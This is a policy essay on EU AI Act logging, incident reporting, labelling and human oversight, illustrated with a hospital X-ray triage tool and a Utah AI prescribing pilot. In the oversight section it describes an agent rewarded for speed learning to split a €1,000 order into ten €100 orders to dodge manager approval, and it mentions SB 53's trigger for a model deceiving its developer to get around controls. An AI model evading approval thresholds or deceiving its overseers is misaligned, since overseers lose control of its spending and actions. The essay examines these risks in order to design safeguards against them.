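The accuracy duty in Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, and answering questions about the news is not a high-risk use. A chatbot's provider has to mark its answer about an earthquake as artificial, but Article 15 doesn't require the death toll to be right. The broadcasters asked AI companies to publish their error rates by language and market. This would be a modest first step that would let outsiders see whether the newer models are better.

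### Whether labels do more harm than good

One objection to AI labels is that they make people distrust even true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline "false". It arose mainly because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

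That finding suggests that labels should state what the AI did. A reader who learns that AI translated an article has less reason to doubt the article than one who sees only the label "AI". The EU code should therefore have required the words "generated" and "modified".

Labeling some fakes could also lead people to trust the unlabeled ones. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found such an effect with fact-checkers' warnings. Without warnings, people were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share 16% of those with warnings and 36% of those without. When the researchers also labeled some true headlines as verified, the figure for unlabeled false headlines dropped to 27%.

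Those warnings were about truth, not AI, so an AI icon may have a weaker or stronger effect. But the risk is plausible, because the most deceptive fakes are the least likely to have labels. The experiment also supports signing genuine recordings, so that people learn to ask for evidence of origin instead of treating a missing AI label as a good sign.

Labels may also fail to stop a fake video from influencing people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt, even after a specific warning that the video was fake. A label on the video of the radiologist would help, but the hospital would still need to publish evidence about its tool.

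The last objection, that integrity rules restrict speech, has already succeeded in court. AB 2839, a 2024 California law, restricted deceptive election deepfakes and required satirists to label theirs in letters as large as the largest text on the screen. One satirist showed that the label would fill his whole video, and a federal judge struck down the law in August 2025.

The objection is much weaker against Article 50(2), which requires the company that makes the generator to add a hidden mark and doesn't prevent anyone from publishing. Article 50(4) does compel people to speak, but its requirements for satire are lighter than California's were. Privacy is the stronger concern, because a signed record could reveal who made a video, which might endanger someone who films police violence. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, warned during the drafting of the EU code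 that companies would disagree about what counts as personal data in these records. The final text encourages providers to leave out private information and to keep any that is necessary separate from the AI mark.

Under China's rules, labelling can also help to identify people. Users may ask for content without a visible label, but the service must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. A mark that identifies the generator but not the user would meet the purpose of Article 50 without creating such a record.

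## Logs and incident reports

Suppose the triage tool leaves an X-ray of a collapsed lung unflagged and the patient waits more than four hours. The provider says the tool met its declared accuracy. The hospital says its staff followed the instructions, and the doctor on duty doesn't remember the image. All three may be honest, but without a record of which version of the tool was running, what it returned and when a doctor opened the X-ray, nobody, including a regulator, can establish whether one of them made a mistake or this was one of the misses that a sensitivity of 95% allows.

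The EU AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring by both provider and deployer. Article 12 lists what an entry must contain only for remote biometric identification.

CEN's draft standard *prEN 18229-1*, which went out for comment in May 2026, turns Article 12 into detailed requirements and refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in general. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this split as deliberate, with the international standard providing the technical specification and the European one linking it to EU law. Neither standard was final in June 2026. The European one is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before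 the first high-risk duties begin.

### A sample entry

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists the usual parts of a log entry: a timestamp, the source, an event type code, the data and a severity level. An entry for the triage tool might look like this (all details are invented).

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2029, 06:31:08, UTC+1 |
| Event and severity | Doctor overrode the tool; high |
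| System version | Triage tool 4.2.1, set to flag at a probability of 10% or more |
| Input | X-ray 88213, adult, portable scanner model B, with a hash of the image |
| Output | Not flagged, at 02:14:37 |
| Stated confidence | 6% probability of an urgent finding |
| Tools used | Image-quality check passed; four-hour timer moved the X-ray to the top of the list at 06:14:37; explanation model not called |
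| Reviewer | Doctor R-017, who recorded a collapsed lung |
| Link to previous entry | Hash of entry 51,406 |

An investigator can see that the timer worked and that a doctor recorded the finding within 17 minutes of it. The setting in the third row could matter most. If the provider had tested the tool with a cut-off of 5%, it would have flagged this X-ray at that setting, and the investigator would next look for the entry showing who raised the cut-off.

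The entry doesn't show why the tool rated the X-ray at only 6%. To study that, the provider needs the image and a working copy of version 4.2.1, so a provider that deletes old versions makes its logs much less useful.

The European draft defines traceability more narrowly than most patients would. Logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose, but a tool can meet both conditions and still miss a collapsed lung. The reviewer's identity is just as important here, because the patient's wait depended on the doctor as well as the tool, yet Article 12 expressly requires logging it only for biometric identification.

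### Choosing events and keeping the records

Logging everything can slow a system down and cost a lot, and developers often can't know which events matter until people are using the system. Both drafts therefore tie the choice of events to risk. For each hazard it identified under Article 9, the triage tool's provider would decide what somebody would need to see to notice or reconstruct it. For instance, the log would have to include the patient's age group to detect use on children, and the doctor's later reading to detect missed findings.

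An "event" in the European draft can also be an expected change that doesn't happen. For example, if the connection to a scanner fails and the tool never scores an X-ray, the log should record the missing score. The provider must keep reassessing which events to log. Under the international draft, its technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing those events and specify what happens when the log runs out of memory.

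Some log entries are meant to reveal a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A new software version is easy to log, but if a hospital gradually starts using the tool on outpatients, the change is harder to notice and would show up only as a shift in the inputs.

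*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, subject to data protection law. That is long enough to discover that software missed a collapsed lung, but a tumour it missed on a screening mammogram may not come to light until the next appointment, two or three years later. The European draft has a better rule. If a hazard can cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people could identify the harm and attribute it. Storage costs are a minor obstacle for the triage tool, since 20,000 entries a year at 2 kilobytes each take up only 40 megabytes.

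Logs also need protection from the people they might incriminate. A common technique is to put a hash of each entry into the next one, as in the last row of the sample. If someone later changed the 6% to 12%, that entry's hash would no longer match the copy in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the hospital should send the latest one to an outside party each day. This makes tampering detectable, but it can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

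The special rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police watchlist, are more precise. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The system doesn't have to log faces that match nobody, which protects passers-by. But this means an investigator can't use the required records to find out how many wanted people the system failed to recognise.

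### When an agent works through several companies

The triage tool scores an image once, but a recruitment agent might read an application with one company's model, search a second company's database, check a third's calendar and send a rejection through a fourth's email service. Each company has its own log, clock and deletion schedule. If two clocks differ by a few seconds, the rejection may appear to come before the search that led to it.

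The usual remedy is to give the task one reference number and pass it along with every request, so that an investigator can join the logs afterwards. All the companies have to cooperate, and one gap in the logs can leave out the decisive step. If each of 50 steps had a 99% chance of being recorded properly, and failures were independent, about 61% of tasks would have a complete record.

Logs should also record changes to an agent's memory. An agent may reject an applicant because of a note it saved three weeks earlier, or one that another agent put in a shared memory. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes documented memory updates among the conditions for accountability, along with traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs and policies with version numbers. Ordinary software outside the model should record these things, because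 an agent's own account of its reasoning can omit what influenced its decision.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. They advise providers to start with an inventory of everything the agent can do, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. That seems right, since providers cannot decide which actions to log until they know what the agent can do. They also found that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

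### Who has to report an incident

Logs stay with companies and hospitals until somebody asks for them. Incident reports are supposed to tell the authorities when to ask.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Applies since August 2026, but most other high-risk duties do not yet |
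| EU code for general-purpose models | Similar harms linked to a model; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for most others | AI Office | Voluntary, but the Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to report |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
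| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The first row is not fully settled because the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk when it amended the Act in July 2026, but kept the start date of Article 73. Providers of high-risk systems therefore already have a duty to report, while the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission also missed its 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) dates the consultation on a draft to 26 September.

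The triage tool is another exception, because Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the tool missed a collapsed lung and a patient was harmed as a result, the provider would report it under the EU's medical device law, which has similar deadlines. This avoids duplicate reports, but an AI regulator looking for patterns across sectors would have to get the medical cases elsewhere.

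For other high-risk systems, the reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Otherwise, an early fix could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The authority has seven days to act.

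The EU code and SB 53 differ most over stolen model weights. Signatories of the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anybody is hurt, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In California, theft of the weights must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The thief may therefore have had the model for months before a report is required.

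The reports also differ in depth. The code requires the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A Californian report needs the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of the model (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A shorter report is quicker to file, but other developers could learn little from it.

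Most of these triggers require actual harm. If an AI system that helped to run a gas network made a dangerous error and an engineer corrected it in time, Article 73 would not require a report. Safety engineers call this a near miss, and near misses are valuable because they are much more common than injuries. The EU's medical device law also covers incidents that might have led to death or serious harm, so the triage tool's provider could have to report the missed collapsed lung in the sample entry even if the patient recovered fully. SB 53 has one trigger that doesn't require actual harm, which applies when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

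### What public databases can show

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news reports about AI and group those that describe the same event. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies on public submissions and volunteer editors. Both provide good evidence that a particular kind of failure has happened somewhere. A provider listing hazards under Article 9 could search them, and would find it hard to argue later that a failure with twenty entries was unforeseeable.

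Incident databases can't show how often AI fails, partly because they tend to miss failures that get no press coverage. A fake video of a film star gets hundreds of articles, but if an AI system misses a collapsed lung in a provincial hospital, nobody reports it, and it may never be recognised as an AI failure. The databases also don't count how often people use the systems, so a rise in incidents doesn't necessarily mean a higher failure rate. If recorded incidents doubled from 40 to 80 while use grew fourfold, the rate per use would have halved.

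Compulsory reports should eventually give better counts. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). But there are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous account could identify the company, so the state may have to leave out the details most useful to other developers. In the EU, the Commission's draft guidance aims to align with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Shared categories would at least let researchers compare the two sets of reports.

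### Privacy and the fear of reporting

The log that protects the patient in the example also contains data about the patient's health and shows when a doctor did her work. Data protection law requires hospitals to collect only the data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, which makes it harder to justify keeping detailed logs for years. Codes such as X-ray 88213 and doctor R-017 in the sample entry help, because the hospital can keep the key to them in a separate system. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the international draft allows outsiders to receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and deletion.

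Replacing doctors' names with codes doesn't hide their identities from the hospital that employs them, because it holds the key. If the hospital used the logs to rank doctors by how often they overrode the tool, some would stop overriding it. A hospital can reduce this risk by opening individual records only when it investigates an incident.

Companies have a similar worry about incident reports. The Commission states in its guidance that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this will hold in practice. A report can still lead a regulator or an injured person's lawyer to the evidence, and liability may then depend on the company's own records. Careful companies are also at a disadvantage, because a provider that logs thoroughly and reports twelve incidents looks more dangerous than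 a rival that logs poorly and reports two.

According to the National Law Review, SB 53 protects employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. This helps when a company hides an incident that its staff know about, but not when nobody noticed the incident.

### The aviation model

People who want a safer way to report usually cite aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew.

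The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before analysing the reports. The FAA does not use them to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

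Its central idea is to separate the people who learn from mistakes from the people who punish mistakes. That would suit hospital staff well. A doctor who nearly accepted a wrong result from the triage tool could report the near miss without fearing for her job. But the comparison with AI fails in several ways.

Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, and they have a strong personal interest in preventing the next one. But a doctor may never learn that an unflagged X-ray waited too long. For AI, evidence of many near misses will have to come from logs, such as a monthly count of overrides, rather than from people's memories.

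NASA's scheme also protects individuals, whereas the reporter under Article 73 or SB 53 is a company. Waiving a pilot's penalty for an honest mistake does the public little harm, but waiving a developer's could excuse a decision to release a model without adequate tests. Aviation supplements voluntary reports with compulsory accident investigations and flight recorders, so an inquiry can continue even if a pilot says nothing. Few AI incidents get a comparable independent investigation.

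Airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so they benefit from one another's warnings. But AI developers compete over the details that would explain many incidents, and a fix for one model may not work on another. Even in aviation, the number of voluntary reports can't be used as an accident rate, because it depends on who chooses to report.

A workable scheme for AI would therefore protect the engineer or doctor who reports a near miss, but still require the company to report actual harm and leave the company open to penalties. The body that receives the protected reports should be separate from the regulator, as NASA is from the FAA. None of the four laws and codes in the table creates such a body.

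## Human oversight: what it is for and how it is specified

An incident report protects the next patient only if somebody reads it and can change or stop the system. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop an AI system. The case for it rests on several separate claims, some stronger than others, although policy documents often treat the need for it as obvious.

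### Why the other requirements might need people

The argument has four premises:

1. Specifications leave cases out.
2. Tests cover only a sample of the conditions a system will meet.
3. Somebody must have the authority to stop a system.
4. People affected by a system need someone who can answer them and correct mistakes.

If all four premises are true, requirements for accuracy, security or logging can't fully protect people unless somebody oversees the system. But each premise supports human oversight only if automatic safeguards couldn't provide the same protection.

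A person has to decide what the hospital wants when the triage tool's specification doesn't cover a case. The specification lists the findings that count as urgent. Suppose an X-ray shows a surgical sponge left in a patient's chest, which isn't on the list. The tool would meet its specification without flagging the sponge. A doctor would act, because her job is to look after the patient. Software could do part of this work, for instance by moving any unusual image to the top of the queue. A more general model might even recognise the sponge, but its instructions would leave out other cases.

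The case for relying on human reviewers is weaker than it looks when a tool meets conditions it wasn't tested in. If a new scanner made a hospital's tool flag far more X-rays, monitoring software would probably notice before a doctor who sees a few dozen images per shift. The hospital needs a safeguard that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the tool. A second model trained on the same images might fail on the same scanner. A radiologist is a useful check because she tends to make different mistakes, but a program built differently could also have that advantage.

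**Authority to stop.** An automatic shut-off is faster than a person, but someone must still choose what triggers it and decide when the tool may run again. Stopping the tool can also harm patients. In the invented figures used for Article 9, 40 urgent patients a year came to harm in the ordinary queue and one a year with the tool, so a month without it would mean about three extra injuries. Someone whom patients can hold to account should decide whether to accept those injuries while engineers investigate a suspected fault, because that is a judgement about patients' interests.

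The system must also be unable to prevent a person from stopping it. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that, under recital 73 of the AI Act, high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they can't override. This matters most for agents. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, can lead an agent to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for finishing purchases quickly might learn to split a €1,000 order into ten orders of €100, each just below the amount that needs a manager's approval. A spending cap in ordinary software outside the model would prevent that.

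Software can correct many mistakes. If a bank's system refuses a loan because it misread a payslip, the applicant can upload the payslip again and the system can recalculate. But software can't take responsibility for the refusal, or decide that the bank's rule is unfair to this applicant and make an exception on the bank's behalf. EU data protection law gives people the right to contest many fully automated decisions and to obtain human intervention.

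The argument therefore shows that AI systems need people who have authority over them and people who are accountable for them, but not that a person must approve every output, since automatic checks can catch many unusual cases and changed conditions. It also assumes that overseers notice errors, which experiments have put in doubt.

### Four forms of oversight

"Human oversight" can refer to quite different jobs.

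| Form | Example with the triage tool | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A doctor confirms every result before the X-ray takes its place in the queue | A few decisions that are hard to undo | Slow, and approval can become a habit |
| Monitoring, with power to intervene | A radiographer watches the queue and can move any X-ray | Faults that a person can see in time | Attention fades when little goes wrong |
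| Reviewing afterwards | Doctors read the unflagged X-rays within 24 hours | Mistakes that people can still put right | The harm may come first |
| Governing the whole system | A hospital committee decides where to use the tool and can withdraw it | Patterns across many patients | Too slow to help one patient |

Having a person approve each action quickly takes up a lot of staff time, though it sounds like the safest option. If a shop's agent handled 3,000 refunds a day and each check took 30 seconds, the checks would take 25 hours of staff time a day. Managers would then have a reason to want faster checks, and a clerk who spends only five seconds on each refund isn't really checking it.

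A hospital will usually need more than one form of human oversight. A doctor on a night shift can rescue one patient, but she is unlikely to notice that the tool misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men, which a committee might notice from six months of results.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system where that is technically feasible, or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

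- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where applying it would be disproportionate.

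VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes a split in which providers have design and information duties and deployers have operational duties. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that deployed a high-risk system would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Responsibility for automation bias is hard to assign to either the provider or the deployer alone. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital using the system decides how many X-rays a doctor must read in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. Their criticism seems right, because a tired doctor may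 know about automation bias and still accept a wrong result.

A checklist based on Article 14 would be weak evidence that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that such a list could grow indefinitely, from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift, and still fail to reduce risk. It discusses empirical testing as an alternative. For the triage tool, a test would measure how often doctors press the override button when the tool is wrong, instead of only recording that the button exists.

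### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 covers Article 14. DIN published it in Germany on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Guides written before the series was renumbered, including VDE's and one from AESIA (2025), refer to Part 1 instead. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a separate international draft, covers the same subject.

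The European draft costs at least €105.20, but DIN publishes the contents list free of charge. Its headings start with risk: providers identify scenarios, consider the time available to react, choose and document measures, and deal with overload and conflict. For the triage tool, with invented figures, that work might look like this:

1. Risk scenario: at two in the morning, the tool leaves a collapsed lung unflagged while one doctor covers both the wards and the emergency department.
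2. Reaction time: suppose such patients begin to suffer serious harm after six hours. The software moves the X-ray to the top of the list after four. If the doctor opens it within an hour and starts treatment half an hour later, there are 30 minutes to spare. If she takes three hours to reach it, the oversight has failed even though the timer worked.
3. Overload: suppose one radiologist covers twelve hospitals at night, and each sends her four flagged X-rays in the same hour. At five minutes each, she has four hours of work to do in one. The provider should state how many flags one person can handle, and the hospitals need a second radiologist on call.
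4. Conflict: the emergency doctor wants to dismiss a flag and the radiologist wants to keep it. The hospital needs to settle beforehand whose decision stands.

The draft then groups oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review would include doctors reading the unflagged X-rays within 24 hours. The four-hour timer is an alert-triggered intervention, because it alerts a doctor only when something needs attention. Continuous monitoring is better suited to a system whose state changes from moment to moment, such as a warehouse robot, than to a queue of X-rays.

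The three do not include approving each action. The closest provision is in the part on remote biometric identification, where one clause covers technically preventing unreviewed identifications from leaving the system. Other clauses there cover the competence and independence of reviewers. Independence matters because a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed a match may simply agree.

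Four functions have clauses of their own:

- Disregard: the doctor ignores a flag and reads the X-ray in its normal turn.
- Override: she marks an unflagged X-ray as urgent, and the queue changes.
- Reverse: staff undo something the tool has already done, such as reordering the whole queue after a faulty update.
- Move to a safe state: the tool stops, and every X-ray goes back to the ordinary queue.

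Reversal is the hardest to guarantee. A hospital can restore a queue, but a recruitment agent can't unsend a rejection email, so the deployer would need to delay such emails long enough for someone to stop them. A safe state also needs preparation, which for the triage tool means having extra doctors ready to work through the ordinary queue.

The draft also goes beyond awareness of automation bias and includes a clause on testing for it. One possible test uses X-rays of collapsed lungs that the tool is known to have missed. Each radiologist in one group reads half of them with the tool's result visible and half without it, and a second group swaps the halves. If the radiologists find 90% of the collapsed lungs unaided but only 75% after seeing that the tool raised no flag, the wrong result has lowered their detection rate by 15 percentage points. Clause 5 of the sample clinical profile, under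 which doctors must correct at least 80% of the tool's errors, lacks this comparison. A hospital that fell below 80% couldn't tell whether its doctors relied too much on the tool or the images were difficult.

Another heading, "Limitations on residual risk", comes under measures that deployers carry out. It seems to address the temptation for a provider to leave a serious fault in its product and tell the hospital to watch for it.

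### When nobody can react in time

Software that screens card payments for fraud has a fraction of a second to accept or refuse each one, so no person could approve or stop them individually. The draft's part on risk management has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Its placement there suggests that a provider would have to justify and document the infeasibility, and control the risk in some other way.

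The bank could set limits for the payment software beforehand, such as a maximum number of refusals per hour, and have it switch to simpler rules if it exceeds them. Staff could review refusals the same day, and customers could phone someone authorized to release a payment. People would still oversee the system, though not each decision.

This provision is necessary, but it would be easy to abuse. Having a doctor read every X-ray within minutes is expensive at night, but it is technically feasible. A provider should have to show, using the reaction time from its own risk scenario, that no trained person could react in the time available. If the harm is irreversible, nobody can intervene in time, and no automatic limit can contain it, the system shouldn't be used. The Ethics Advice Mechanism partly supports this approach by recommending stronger human oversight for deployments that are highly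 autonomous or difficult to reverse.

### What makes an overseer effective

A stop button achieves nothing if the person beside it doesn't know when to press it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues start from the claim that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and set out four conditions that an overseer must meet. For a doctor overseeing the triage tool, they would mean the following:

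- **Causal power.** She can change what happens to the patient. She has little of it if her screen shows only flagged X-rays, or if the patient has already gone home and nobody has a phone number.
- **Access to relevant information.** She can see the image, the referral note and the tool's known weaknesses. "6% probability of an urgent finding" doesn't help much if nobody has told her that the tool does badly with portable scanners.
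- **Self-control.** She can act on her own judgement. Exhaustion at the end of a twelve-hour shift can take that away.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to catch the tool's mistakes. A hospital that pays her per X-ray, or questions her whenever she disagrees with the tool, gives her reasons to want something else.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This account helps a hospital work out why oversight is failing. For example, more training won't help a doctor who lacks the power to reorder the queue.

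Article 14 covers causal power and information fairly well through the stop button, the override and the duty to make outputs understandable. It addresses self-control mainly through awareness of automation bias. The requirements barely address fitting intentions, since a person can have the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires and still mainly want to finish the queue.

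The conditions require the overseer to have "sufficient" causal power and "suitable" access to information, but they set no threshold for either, just as Article 15 sets none for "appropriate" accuracy. Even a well-rested, conscientious doctor with every tool she needs will miss some faint collapsed lungs, so someone still has to measure the results of oversight, though the conditions can explain why a result is poor.

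### The Utah prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah authorised Nolla Health to let its AI issue new prescriptions for acne, chosen only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

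Utah governs the system as a whole. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't approve a pilot alone, because the agency that regulates the profession must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the terms and lasts twelve months from the day the service opens. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and everyone who signed must approve any change to that proposal in writing. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement by the state.

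Starting with full approval and relaxing it gradually is sensible, but each relaxation should depend on what the physicians found, because reaching the 100th patient only shows that 100 people have used the service.

**From approval to later review.** Suppose the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. An error-free run also means little if the physician approves everything by habit. To check for this, Nolla could slip in some prescriptions known to be wrong and count how many the physician rejects.

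The first 100 patients may include hardly anyone who is pregnant or has another skin disease that looks like acne, and some acne treatments are unsuitable in pregnancy. The company should test such cases with simulated patients before it stops approving prescriptions in advance. It should also show that a physician reviews each decision soon enough to cancel the prescription or warn the patient before much harm is done. Acne treatment is a much better place to try later review than drugs such as blood thinners, because a patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin.

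**From review of everyone to a sample.** With 500 patients and no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate falls to about 0.6%. That is much better evidence, but it covers only errors a physician can recognise from the file. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work. If Nolla reached its 500th patient in three weeks, nobody would yet know how most patients had fared. The final step, reviewing only a sample, should therefore wait for follow-up results, including side effects and diagnoses that another doctor later corrected.

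Sample size also matters. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them seriously wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. On average it would take about five weeks to find the first, and by then the AI would have issued about ten seriously wrong prescriptions. Random sampling can estimate the error rate over a few months, but it protects few patients. The physician should also check all the prescriptions that look risky, such as those for patients who report an allergy.

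Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, has a better counting rule. A physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class makes sense because good results with one drug don't show that the AI handles another safely. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to the authorities in April with concerns about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

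Oversight should also be able to tighten again. If Nolla changes the underlying model or adds a drug to the list, a physician should go back to approving prescriptions in advance until there are new results. One serious error in a weekly sample should at least bring back review of every decision while the company looks for the cause.

Nolla spends less on physicians each time oversight loosens, so it shouldn't be the one to judge whether the evidence is good enough to loosen it. The agreement lets outside auditors vetted by the state receive patient data with identifying details removed, and they could make that judgement before each change.

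## Whether human overseers catch errors

A doctor who reviews an AI system's output can correct its mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it was right. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that she corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

The triage tool sorted 9.9% of its 10,000 X-rays wrongly, so c must be about nine times f. For a system with an error rate of 1%, c must be 99 times f.

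Suppose the doctor corrects 80% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct results. She would correct 792 of the triage tool's 990 errors and add about 450 new ones, leaving roughly 650. If the tool had made only 100 errors, she would correct 80 and add 495, leaving 515, more than five times as many as the tool made alone. A better tool therefore needs a better reviewer, but people search less well when there is little to find. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

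The formula gives false alarms and misses equal weight. The triage tool makes 980 false alarms and 10 misses, so a doctor who cleared 800 false alarms but also dismissed 10 correct flags would cut the total from 990 to 200 while doubling the number of missed patients. A hospital should therefore measure c and f separately for each kind of error. Clause 5 of the sample clinical profile requires doctors to correct 80% of the tool's errors but doesn't limit f. At that correction rate, review stops reducing the total once doctors spoil about 9% of the correct results.

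### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

Much depended on which was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One team had used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

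| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review will become less useful as AI improves. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI now beats people at many more tasks, so those tasks now fall in the group where a reviewer made results worse. However, in nearly all the experiments, the AI advised and a person made the final choice. Only three gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, too few to show whether that works better.

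In a more recent experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

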